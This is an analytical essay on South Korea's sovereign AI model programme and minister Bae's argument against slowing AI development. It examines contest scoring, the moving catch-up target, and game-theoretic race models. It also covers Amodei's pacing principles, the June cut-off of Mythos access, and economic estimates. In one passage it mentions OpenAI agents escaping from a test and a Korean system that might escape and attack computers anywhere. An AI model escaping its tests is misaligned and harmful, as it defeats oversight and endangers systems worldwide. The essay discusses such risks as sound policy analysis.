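Naver's fault was to have used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models. Encoders are separate networks that turn pictures and sound into a form the main language model can process. Kan and colleagues have some sympathy for the company. They write that the rules were unclear at first about what teams could borrow from open models, and that the government settled the matter only after the teams had submitted their work. Teams could use a foreign design but had to train every component themselves from scratch. Naver said it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time.

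The rule makes sense for a project about independence, since a team that borrows a component has not shown that it can make one. Applying it to already finished work is harder to defend. Because of the decision, the project also lost one of the few Korean companies that had trained large language models before ChatGPT appeared.

The government held an extra contest to fill the gap and admitted Motif, which had split off from the software company Moreh in February 2025. By 13 August, Artificial Analysis had scored new models from all four teams. Motif had the highest test score but was eliminated when the second-round results came out on 18 August.

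Of the 40 marks for tests, 25 depended on the Artificial Analysis index and 15 on a confidential test by a government agency. Motif did best on the tests and worst on the other two parts. If the organisers converted index scores into marks in direct proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index gave it only four more marks out of 100, which a modest difference in the experts' opinion could cancel.

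Kan and colleagues call the result "baffling". They report that users knew whose model they were trying, which may have helped the well-known companies. They also report that ten outside experts scored vague qualities such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", on which a large company has an advantage. They heard, too, that some experts feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad. That objection would be odd, because the project requires the teams to publish their technology for anyone to use.

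The judges' position has some merit. Kan and colleagues concede that Motif may have tuned its model to the tests. Upstage and SK Telecom argued that a single index cannot establish how mature a model is, and a member of the National AI Strategy Committee's technology subcommittee told Kim that such tests do not fully capture the work of AI agents. A government that wants a model for offices and factories also has reason to ask whether a company of 30 people could support it. But these are reasons to test practical work more rigorously, which the trials did not do because they were not blind.

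Bae defended the project on 26 August, saying it was meant to foster an ecosystem in which several companies compete and grow, and was never meant to produce one national model, according to Money Today. A tournament that keeps eliminating companies is an awkward way to do this. Someone in the industry told Nam there had been concern from the start that customers would take elimination as proof of poor technology.

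Bae himself had doubts about the design. On 25 August he told the cabinet that the government had made the project a competition because the country had so few chips, and that it could not continue this way. That month he also said that its evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". He had therefore already lost confidence in how his ministry measured Korea's distance from the frontier when he promised in September to catch up.

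### Ninety-five per cent of a moving target

The target is 95 per cent of the leaders' performance, so it rises as the leaders improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the highest score on the index was 63 on 6 August, which put the target just under 60. Kimi K3, at 60, would have met it. By 1 September the highest score was 66 and the target had risen to 62.7. Kimi K3, unchanged, would have missed it, and so would GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model on the list, at 61. A Korean team would therefore have had to outscore OpenAI to meet the target in September.

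The mark also rises while a team works toward it. Upstage, at 42, needed about 21 more points to reach the September mark. If the best score rises by 12 points over the following year, to 78, the mark will be 74.1 and Upstage will need to have gained 32 points. It would have to improve more than two and a half times as fast as the leader to reach the mark that year, and then nearly as fast as the leader to stay there.

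The percentage also depends on the choice of tests. SK Telecom's A.X K2 had 83 per cent of Solar Pro 4's score on the August version of the index and 64 per cent on the autumn version, which used harder tests. A government could therefore miss its target, or come much nearer to it, by changing the tests. The "95 per cent" target is definite only if it specifies the tests, the rival models and the date.

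Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI, data and policy at Gachon University, made a similar point in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), saying that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different." By October, Bae was describing a looser aim for the project, to bring the Korean models closer to the open-weight models in use around the world. Those models are improving too, and in August the leading one was already 23 points ahead of Upstage's entry.

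## Does a country that is behind have less reason to slow down?

A country well behind the frontier has less reason to slow down, because its models add little to the dangers that worried Amodei. It also has reason to hope that the leaders will slow down, since that would make them easier to catch. In the passages reporters quoted, Bae argued only against a slowdown in South Korea and did not discuss whether one in America would help South Korea.

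With one unstated step added, his argument has five premises:

1. The call to slow AI applies to South Korea as well as to the leaders.
2. South Korea is behind the leaders.
3. A leader that slows down stays in front, but a follower that slows down falls further behind.
4. A country without models close to AGI could suffer in its industry, economy and national security.
5. Slowing down in South Korea would do little to make the world safer.

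Bae concluded that the country had no room to slow down. His argument assumes that a Korean slowdown would do little for safety, though he did not say so. If a slowdown prevented a disaster, losing some ground might be worthwhile. The test scores clearly show that South Korea is behind, but the warning about life without a near-AGI model is still a forecast.

### Did anyone ask South Korea to slow down?

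The duties that Amodei proposed in September were for frontier companies, and no Korean company was near the frontier. A related open letter urged the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economics paper prompted by the debate, reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter.

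Bae's post also addressed a question Koreans had begun to ask, which was whether their own country should slow down too. The day after the post, *"200㎞ 달려도 도로에선 100㎞"…한국 AI, 어디서 브레이크 걸까* (김, 2026) reported growing interest in that question. Some people in South Korea took a view close to Park Ji-hwan's and wanted the stronger safeguards to begin when a model reaches the market. The headline compares this to a car that can do 200 kilometres an hour but keeps to 100 on the road.

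On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation and again rejected a pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable. This time his proposal extended beyond the United States. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei meant the principles for the laws of American states and other countries too.

Under these principles, developers would assess the risks of every frontier model as soon as they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and the government could block training runs as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A speed limit would apply to recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day waiting period. Even if South Korea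 copied that rule and every wait completely halted a developer's work, three waits in a year would delay the developer by six weeks, while LG's model was over a year behind.

The last principle, pacing itself, matters most for those who are behind. In September, Amodei suggested either limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research, or blocking models that reach a certain level of capability without matching safety and security. According to Parekh, he now prefers the second. Such a threshold would apply regardless of a developer's nationality or rank. If lawmakers set it near today's frontier, a Korean developer could work as fast as it liked until it reached the threshold, and would then have to meet the same conditions as Anthropic or OpenAI.

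So Bae's first premise was wrong about September and is only partly right about November. It will become true if his plans succeed, because any law written for frontier models would apply to a Korean one.

### The gap after a year

A hypothetical example helps test the claim that a follower loses by slowing down. Here, "one month of progress" means the progress the frontier now makes in a month. Suppose South Korea starts 12 months of progress behind and, at full speed, advances as fast as the leaders. A country that halves its pace makes six months of progress in a year.

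| Who slows to half pace | Gap after one year | Time for Korea to reach today's frontier | How long ago, after one year, the leaders were at Korea's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 months of progress | 12 months | 12 months |
| Only the leaders | 6 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Only Korea | 18 | 24 months | 18 months |
| Both | 12 | 24 months | 18 months |

Bae is right that a country that slows down alone falls further behind, since the gap grows by half in a year. But the gap does not close if every country runs at full speed. To catch up, South Korea must advance faster than the leaders, and that is easiest if the leaders slow down. If they halved their pace and South Korea kept its own, South Korea would catch up in two years. The best outcome for South Korea in the table is therefore the one in which only the Americans slow down, and Bae might have welcomed that while declining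 to join them.

A joint slowdown would not change the gap in capability between South Korea and the leaders, but South Korea would take 24 months to reach today's frontier instead of 12. The country would also look further behind than it was, because people often measure a lag by how long ago the leaders had a comparable model, as in the comparison between LG's newest model and OpenAI's o3. After a year of joint slowing, that method would put South Korea 18 months behind, the same as if it had slowed down alone.

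Bae's wording leaves some doubt about which kind of slowdown he was rejecting. As 박 quotes him, he spoke of a catching-up country lowering its speed *seuseuro*, meaning "by itself" or "of its own accord". The version iNews24 printed omits the word. If he meant "by itself", the arithmetic supports him, but he was rejecting something nobody had proposed. If he meant any voluntary slowdown, including one the leaders joined, he also needed to explain why delay is harmful when the gap stays the same.

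### When followers borrow from leaders

Korea's speed depends on that of other countries, though the table treats it as independent. Even the foundation model project lets teams use foreign designs. Korean industry also relies on Chinese open-weight models, as Bae said at a July press conference (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과*). He also pointed to China's Kimi K3 as proof that a developer could challenge the frontier at low cost.

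Kimi K3 may be a less encouraging example for countries that are behind. *America First*, a newsletter essay on whether the United States could pace AI alone, treats the model as partly a product of American ones. It argues that if Chinese developers advance by learning from the outputs of public American models, slowing those models would slow China too, without a treaty. The writer calls this speculation and grants that Chinese laboratories have very able teams and invented methods that American companies now use. Nobody has measured how much a follower's progress depends on the leaders.

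How much a slowdown changes the gap depends on how much of Korea's progress is borrowed from the leaders. Suppose that half comes from Korea's own work and half from the leaders' open models, papers and outputs, and that the borrowed half slows down when the leaders do. If only the leaders halve their pace, the gap after a year falls to 9 months of progress, compared with 6 if Korea borrowed nothing. If only Korea halves its own effort, the gap grows to 15 months instead of 18, because the borrowed progress continues. For a country that borrowed all its progress, the gap would not change in either case.

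A follower's dependence on the leaders therefore weakens both of its reasons to keep going at full speed. The effect would be delayed, though, because a developer a year behind still has a year of published work to learn from and could keep catching up for a while after the leaders had slowed.

Companies might also slow the release of new models more than their development. *America First* presents this as a way for American companies to keep their lead. For South Korea it would be the worst kind of slowdown, because Korean developers would have less to learn from while the real gap grew unseen. The country therefore has its own reason to support evaluators who can examine the models companies use internally.

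### Would stopping together leave Korea crawling?

Kim Sung-hoon, the chief executive of Upstage, also objected to a joint slowdown. At a government seminar on 1 October, he said that "if we stop together, we will be crawling along the floor", as 김 reported for ZDNet Korea. Kim does not think South Korea can secure its technological sovereignty by relying on a superintelligence made in America or China. He wants the country to move safely but very fast to the stage where AI improves itself.

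If "stop" means a complete halt by everyone, he has a point. South Korea would remain 12 months of progress behind, and short of even today's frontier, for as long as the halt lasted. But Amodei proposes slower progress. In the illustration, Korea is exactly as far behind when all countries slow down together as when they all race, and it still reaches today's frontier in two years if they slow down.

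Kim might reply that AI no longer advances at a steady rate. When a model helps to build its successor, whoever has the better model may also improve faster. Suppose, again only to illustrate, that the leaders have 2 units of capability and Korea has 1, and that both double every year. After a year the leaders have 4 and Korea has 2, so the gap has grown from 1 unit to 2. If both instead take two years to double, the gap after one year is about 1.4. Self-improvement makes racing more dangerous for the country that is behind, and a joint speed limit would make the gap grow more slowly. It would also affect the leaders first, because they have models good enough to speed up their own research.

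His case is stronger if he was thinking of markets. If models stopped improving, the companies with the best ones would keep selling them and spend the revenue on chips and staff. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares based on a potential market of $30 trillion. A joint slowdown could therefore leave the leaders richer and harder to catch even if the capability gap stayed the same. This would matter less if governments also gave followers better access to chips and customers, but Amodei's plan did not promise that. Kim also has an interest in the answer, since Upstage was still competing for government support.

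*하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (2026) gives a fuller version of what Kim told the seminar. He said that slowing down within Korea would lock in the gap and deepen dependence on foreign companies, so the country should first obtain self-improving AI and then consider matching the rest of the world's pace. That order is a problem because Amodei wanted to slow down before self-improvement gets out of hand, and a country that waits until it has such a system will have done the riskiest part of the work without a limit.

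### Prisoners and races

The Korea Herald's editorial *AI acceleration* (2026) took much the same position as Bae. The newspaper published it at 5:30 a.m. on 16 September, a few hours before his post. The editorial took Amodei's warning seriously but argued that a global effort to slow AI was unlikely to work, because the rewards were too large and there were too many developers. It compared the United States and China to players in a prisoner's dilemma.

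Connor Martin had used the same comparison for the AI companies. In the strict form of the dilemma, pressing ahead is better for each player whatever the other does, so both press ahead and both end up worse off than if they had held back together. To avoid this, they need an agreement that each side can check and enforce, and The Korea Herald recommended enforceable rules and international work on testing, incident reporting and verification. It also warned that software changes fast and that few governments or companies would give inspectors the access they need.

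South Korea is outside the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, because its choice would hardly affect whether either country presses ahead. The newspaper therefore needed a separate reason for Korea to keep going. Its reason, which resembles Bae's, was that slowing Korea's own effort "would turn caution into dependency".

It is also uncertain whether the leaders face a true prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models two firms developing a technology that could end both their businesses. When the danger is small compared with the profits, each firm continues regardless of what the other does, as in the dilemma. When the danger is great, each prefers to stop if, and only if, its rival stops. Both firms then want to stop and need only the assurance that the other will too. Without enough trust, they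 can still race until disaster strikes.

Their September paper, written after Amodei's essay, deals directly with leaders and followers. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop, from zero to a common top speed, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. There is no risk of disaster until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and the risk then grows or stays level as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves.

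Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone, in which the follower always develops at full speed. The leader may keep advancing for a time, but it then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Once the firms are level and safety research has caught up with them, both advance only as fast as it does. This is close to Bae's distinction between a leader adjusting its speed and a follower slowing down, and is the best support for his argument in the research on AI races.

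The equilibrium holds only when racing is dangerous enough. In the model, the top speed is 1 and safety research moves at speed *g*. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate, β. The economists use one number, the effective hazard, to summarise the danger of racing from the point where the frontier and safety are level.

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level with safety cannot sustain pacing.
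- From there up to (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With *g* at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The paper's example uses a hazard of 0.9, which lies between them, so either outcome is possible. If the rival will never stop racing, the leader earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit by racing at once, and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing, so it races at once. If the rival will start pacing once the two are level, the leader earns more by pacing until then.

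A country that is behind can therefore justify developing AI at full speed only if the leader believes it will pace itself once it catches up. Bae had not said when Korea would begin to hold back. Kim's plan to catch up and then consider pacing is closer to the model, though a plan only to "consider" it is a weak basis for another country's restraint.

The model has only two profit-seeking firms, and the weaker firm's technology causes no harm itself. Both firms also have the same top speed, so the follower cannot catch up unless the leader slows down. If the assumption of equal top speeds is roughly right, South Korea needs the countries ahead of it to slow down more than it needs to avoid slowing down itself.

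### How close does a follower have to be?

A competitor that is behind can lead the one ahead to take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a model that many later writers on AI races have used. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster.

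How hard the teams compete depends on what the paper calls enmity, which runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.25, the safety level is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If the second team narrows the lead to 0.1, the chance rises to 90 per cent. If the lead stays at 0.25 but enmity is halved, the chance falls to 50 per cent.

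This formula does not include third place, so in the model South Korea could have halved its distance from China without giving an American company any new reason to cut corners. South Korea also has friendlier relations with the United States than China does, which suggests lower enmity if South Korea did come close.

This reassurance holds only while South Korea stays well behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with maximum capability and enmity both set to 1, adding a third team raises the average risk of disaster from 67 to 75 per cent when the teams' capabilities are public but drawn at random. An extra team makes it more likely that someone is close behind the leader, and Bae wanted South Korea to be that close. Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects and mergers to lower the risk, and a Korean effort joined to an ally's would fit that advice better than a separate one.

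They also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another, which seems to be a reason not to use evaluators and incident reports. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later model, qualifies this result by showing that rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close may cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest models for a time, because each can build a lead before the other responds. Their result differs from Armstrong's because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once. Governments and companies can watch each other and react, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide for them.

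All these models assume that players weigh the danger against the prize. The possibility of a serious mistake normally makes waiting more attractive, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how a large enough advantage for the winner removes that incentive. Players then go ahead however big the shared catastrophe might be. Bae's forecast about countries with and without near-AGI models encourages this way of thinking. The more a government believes that coming second would be ruinous, the less safety warnings will influence it.

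### Should followers be exempt?

One objection is that a follower does not stay behind. Anthropic began behind OpenAI and was ahead by the autumn of 2026. Amodei says that the company can do more to raise the industry's safety standards when it leads, but he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds that a company which can set an example from second place has less excuse for racing to first. A country that wants a frontier model to gain influence over AI faces the same criticism.

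The reply is that South Korea is far from repeating Anthropic's rise, and that a rule can change when the country gets closer. It would be wasteful to hold back today's Korean models just because their developers might one day reach the frontier, but reckless to permanently exempt a country that has promised to spend money to get there.

The second objection is harder to answer, because nearly every country can claim to be behind. France and Britain trail the two leaders. China trails the United States, though by much less than South Korea does, and American officials fear its models most. In October, South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee rejected a slowdown partly because the country has to compete with others for third place while it chases the top two, as 박 reported. If being behind any other country is an excuse not to slow down, only the leader lacks one, and it will not slow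 down so much that others overtake it.

A capability threshold avoids the problem because officials would test the model and ignore the ranking. China's best models would probably reach the threshold soon after America's, and Korea's later. Bae's distinction would still apply in practice, without any country having to prove that it was a follower. The remaining difficulty is getting Beijing and Washington to accept the same tests.

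The third objection is that AI risks cross borders. A Korean system that escaped from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, could attack computers anywhere. In the illustration, South Korea reaches today's frontier in 12 months. If Korean models then had the abilities of those agents, the harm from an escape would be just as great, even though American models would be more advanced by then.

A follower has an advantage here because it reaches a dangerous level of capability after others have studied the failures at that level, published some of the remedies and repaired some of the software that an agent might attack. In terms of the September model, safety research has had time to move ahead of the follower's technology. This only helps if the follower uses the remedies. The cross-border objection is therefore a reason to make safeguards a condition of moving fast, but it does not show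 that a country in South Korea's position has to slow down first.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more broadly that racing is unwise even for a government that cares only about its own nation. It defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others, which leads a country both to avoid restraining itself and to try to slow its competitors. Bae opposed restraining South Korea's development but did not call for slowing its competitors. South Korea was also trying to get closer to the leaders rather than beat them to AGI, so the argument applies more directly to the United States than to South Korea.

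### What changed after September

The American and Chinese governments had both rejected Amodei's call, but their positions soon shifted slightly. In September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Each side could learn sooner through a hotline when something has gone wrong, though neither would have to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, quicker information makes restraint easier to sustain. The hotline would work only if both governments learned of incidents from their own companies and were willing to report them to each other.

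The heads of the American AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Amodei, it called for industry-wide measures similar to his embedded evaluators, and Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November. Parekh treats the accord as the industry acting on its own, so its effect depends on the companies doing what they agreed to do.

OpenAI also disclosed on 30 November that it had paused training its most capable models in September, Parekh reports. On the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with the limits rising only as developers prove their safeguards. They did not propose a role for government, a waiting period or a means of enforcement. One company's pause does not mean that frontier development slowed overall, but it weakens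 the assumption that the leaders would hold back only if forced.

Other countries were seeking a role in this. According to 김, Kim Myung-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said on 1 October that the heads of nine countries' institutes would meet the following week to discuss standards, verification and incident response. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

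South Korea belongs to the G20, so it would have a say in the compact, while the hotline would involve only Washington and Beijing. Nothing on the British list requires slower AI development, so Bae could accept all of it without breaking his promise about Korea's AI clock. Independent checks on Korean models would also give other governments some reason to tolerate a country that is behind and doesn't slow down.

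## What does a country lose without its own frontier model?

Bae's main reason for not slowing down was that countries without near-AGI models could fall behind in industry, the economy and national security as well as in technology. Recent events supported his point about security. In June 2026 the American government suddenly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, and South Korea could do nothing about it. His case on growth is weaker, because the available estimates attribute the gains to using AI rather than developing it, and Korean companies can use a foreign model as long as its owner will sell them access.

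His forecast combines three things that can occur separately: building a frontier model, having secure access to one, and using AI widely. A country could build a model that few of its companies use, or use a foreign model in every office and factory without building its own. Bae's wording does not clearly distinguish building from access. In the passage that 안 quoted, he contrasted countries that have secured frontier AI capability with countries that have not. His word for securing, *hwakbo*, means obtaining something, so a country with a dependable contract for a foreign model might count. But the projects he went on to list were all for building models.

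### Ten days of access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, not on general sale. A model that finds software flaws is most useful to whoever has it first, because a defender can repair a flaw before an attacker finds it. Organisations in other countries had to wait for an American company to choose them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the resulting anxiety among middle powers, countries with some international weight but far less than the United States or China. In Seoul this anxiety led to an argument about whether to join Glasswing, a question Bae thought was too narrow.

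Several Korean organisations did join Glasswing, which Anthropic extended on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. *미토스 수출 통제에 韓도 직격탄…정부 "파악 중* (최, 2026) lists the Korean members as Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a public body that protects the country's networks. *SKT, 앤트로픽 ‘클로드 미토스’ 접근권 확보...앤트로픽 ‘글래스윙’ 참여* (전, 2026) reported SK Telecom's access to Claude Mythos on 4 June.

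About ten days after they joined, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its more limited public version, Fable 5. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it believed the order resulted from a misunderstanding. The Korean science ministry said it was checking the facts and discussing a response with a group led by the National Security Office.

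The American government let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all controls on 30 June. On 1 July, 안 reported that Anthropic had restored access for American institutions but was still negotiating over its other partners, and that nobody in Seoul could say when the Korean members would regain access. The newer Mythos 5.1 went only to some vetted American organisations at first. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider programme through which security teams could apply for access, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

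The immediate damage was probably slight, because the Korean members had hardly begun to use the model. A bank that had rebuilt its defences around Mythos would have suffered much more in June. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how much harm a long cut-off would do, but it does show that a contract with an AI company does not protect customers from that company's government.

In July Bae said that governments would increasingly try to control frontier models, which he called "almost like nuclear weapons". He thought that the United States had already moved from open models towards closed ones, and that China might do the same. The comparison does not entirely help his case, because South Korea has no nuclear weapons and relies on an American promise of protection. The equivalent for AI would be a promise of access, which might be much cheaper than building a Korean Mythos, but in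 June the country had no such promise.

### The home-grown security model

The cut-off alarmed Korean security companies, which began planning their own "AI shield", as 윤 (2026) reported in *"미국산 AI 차단에 날벼락"*. Bae then told President Lee's policy briefing on 16 July that Korea would have a specialised cybersecurity AI model by the end of the year, according to Park (2026) in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*.

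Developers would make the security-focused model by fine-tuning Korean models, which means training them further on a smaller body of specialised material, in this case security data and examples of vulnerabilities. Public bodies would use the model first. Lee (2026), in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*, reported that the government would then consider offering it to private companies in late 2026 or early 2027.

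Fine-tuning is far cheaper than building a new frontier model. Bae estimated that a model of the same class as Mythos would require about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, and that the hardware alone would cost roughly 3.5 trillion won ($2.37 billion). Korean developers were receiving support worth 500 to 735 processors, about 5 to 7 percent of that number.

Bae said that current technology was good enough for the security model to find a wide range of vulnerabilities. He may well be right, since many flaws are of familiar kinds and the main difficulty is checking enough software for them. But fine-tuning builds on the original model's abilities, and LG's newest model had failed almost every task in a demanding software test. Attackers can also choose a stronger foreign model. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a country whose AI is weaker than its attackers' has a security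 deficit, and a fine-tuned Korean model would reduce but not remove that deficit.

Even if it were not at the frontier, the Korean model would have two advantages over Mythos: no foreign government could withdraw it, and public bodies could run it on their own machines. Running it locally matters because Anthropic requires data retention in its new access programme, and a ministry might reasonably hesitate to let a foreign company keep records of the weak points in a power grid.

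For security, then, South Korea needs the strongest model it can get and a weaker one that it can always use. A Korean frontier model would meet both needs, but its developers would still have to buy Nvidia's processors, and the American government can restrict those exports too. Even so, the country would be safer from a sudden order, because a ban on processors would stop new deliveries but leave the installed ones running, whereas the June order took effect at once.

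### Does growth come from building AI or using it?

The Bank of Korea and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in *AI and the Korean Economy* (2025) that AI could raise the country's productivity by 1.1 to 3.2 per cent and its gross domestic product (GDP) by 4.2 to 12.6 per cent, depending mainly on how well AI works alongside people. They also estimated that, as the population ages, a shrinking workforce would reduce GDP by 16.5 per cent between 2023 and 2050, and that successful adoption of AI could limit the fall to 5.9 per cent.

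Over those 27 years, the difference averages about 0.4 percentage points of growth a year, which would considerably help a government trying to lift potential growth to 3 per cent. The calculation depends on which jobs AI can assist or replace, not on who trained the model.

No Korean model was near the frontier at the time of a later Bank of Korea survey, also from 2025, but the survey found that just over half of Korean workers were already using generative AI in their jobs. The technology had cut working time by an average of 3.8 per cent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, and the Bank estimated the potential productivity gain at 1 per cent.

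International comparisons lead to a similar conclusion. In *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) expected AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries best placed to benefit, including Britain and the United States. It expected only half as much in some other G7 countries. Britain and the United States both have large finance and technology sectors and fast adoption, but only the United States leads in building models.

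All of these estimates date from 2025 and may well be too low, given how much AI has improved since. Bae's best reply is that they apply to AI as a useful tool, not to a model close to AGI. If such a model could do most intellectual work, its owner might receive a large share of the income that now goes to workers. Tom Reed, introducing an interview with Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, summarizes Leicht's view that the countries owning frontier AI will keep pulling ahead once it becomes a core economic input, while the rest will remain customers or worse.

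Forethought, a research organisation, is more optimistic about the countries that buy AI from others. AI needs other inputs to produce anything, and most of those are outside the United States, so most of the added value should arise there too. This holds only if other countries can get frontier models. It also depends on the price, because a seller without competitors could keep much of the gain. Competition from cheaper models limits what the leaders can charge, and a Korean model could add to that competition without being the best in the world.

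Korean industry has its own asset in its workers' knowledge. *Korea's blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports a discussion in which Lim Jong-in proposed turning the know-how of experienced shipyard welders into data for training humanoid robots. The shipyards own that knowledge whichever company makes the underlying model. Bae himself said on 29 September that not all industrial AI must be a massive frontier model. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) goes further, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

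Korean industry also faces a threat from China that began before the current AI race. On 14 September, two days before Bae's post, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, published a study of Korean manufacturing. 虎嗅网's *韩国最高层押上800万亿韩元, 揭开存储繁荣背后的“窄化”风险* (2026) is a Chinese translation of the study. It covers ten advanced industries that make up a quarter of the Korean economy. Between 2018 and 2022, China increased its output in these industries by $611.5 billion and South Korea by only $7.4 billion. Most of this growth came before ChatGPT appeared, so it had little to do with frontier models. The think tank recommends faster innovation, joint work with allies, and public support that ends when a project misses its targets.

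### What Samsung and SK hynix stand to lose

South Korea already makes a great deal of money from AI without a frontier model. The processors in AI data centres need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked to supply data very quickly. SK hynix is a crucial supplier of it, and Samsung has also profited from the AI boom. According to 虎嗅网, the country exported more semiconductors in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and semiconductors accounted for about 73 per cent of export growth from January to July.

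Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter was 107.4 trillion won. At that rate, it took three days to earn the 3.5 trillion won that Bae wanted for a Mythos-class model's hardware. Not all of the profit came from AI, but it did not come from phones. Samsung's phone sales were dismal, and it cut phone production by nearly 30 per cent. The governor of the Bank of Korea, Shin Hyun-song, spoke of a "K-shaped" economy, in which some industries and households rise while others sink.

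Bae did not mention this interest in the passages of his post that reporters quoted. IT Home, following Bloomberg, noted that Samsung and SK hynix were among the main beneficiaries of the data-centre boom, but only as background. There is no evidence that the chipmakers influenced the post. Still, a minister whose country depends on them so heavily has a reason to dislike talk of a slowdown, and readers of his argument should know that.

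A slowdown in South Korea alone would hardly affect the two companies, because they depend on American companies' spending and Korean developers use a tiny share of the world's AI chips. The damage from an American slowdown would vary with its form. A limit on computing power for capabilities research, which Amodei suggested in September, could reduce chip orders directly. A safety threshold for new models, which he preferred by November, would still let American developers buy chips for models already on sale, though they might order fewer if they expected a delay before the next release.

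This gives South Korea conflicting interests. If American AI companies slowed down, Korean AI developers could catch up more easily, but Korean chipmakers would sell less. For now, the chipmakers matter much more to the economy. Bae avoided the conflict by writing only about Korea's own speed.

### When would a national frontier model pay?

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, proposes that middle powers base their choices on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the top models are than cheap substitutes such as open-weight ones. Each of these two variables can be high or low, which gives four possible worlds. The study calls them Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

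Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. One or a few companies have systems that others cannot easily copy, partly because these companies have learned to prevent distillation. The American government has the means and the motive to keep the best models from foreigners, as it briefly did in June. The table applies the two variables to South Korea.

| Frontier progress | Frontier premium | Would a Korean frontier model pay? |
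|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large (Chokepoint World) | Yes, if Korea could build one in time, which is unlikely |
| Slow | Large | Probably |
| Fast | Small | Rarely, since it would soon be out of date and cheap substitutes would exist |
| Slow | Small | No, except as a source of skills or prestige |

Bae's forecast fits the Chokepoint World scenario. A large and growing gap between countries with near-AGI models and those without them would make a Korean one valuable but very hard to build. Korean developers could no longer learn much from the leaders and would have to catch up with models that were improving faster and faster. Winter-Levy and colleagues think the best option for some middle powers in this scenario may be a position in the AI supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

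The case for building a Korean frontier model is strongest when the premium is large and progress is slow. Foreign restrictions would still hurt Korea, but a Korean team would have time to catch up and its model would stay useful for longer. If American and Chinese companies slowed down, conditions would move closer to these. Bae's frontier programme would therefore have better prospects under the policy he was arguing against, as long as Korea was exempt until it got close to the frontier.

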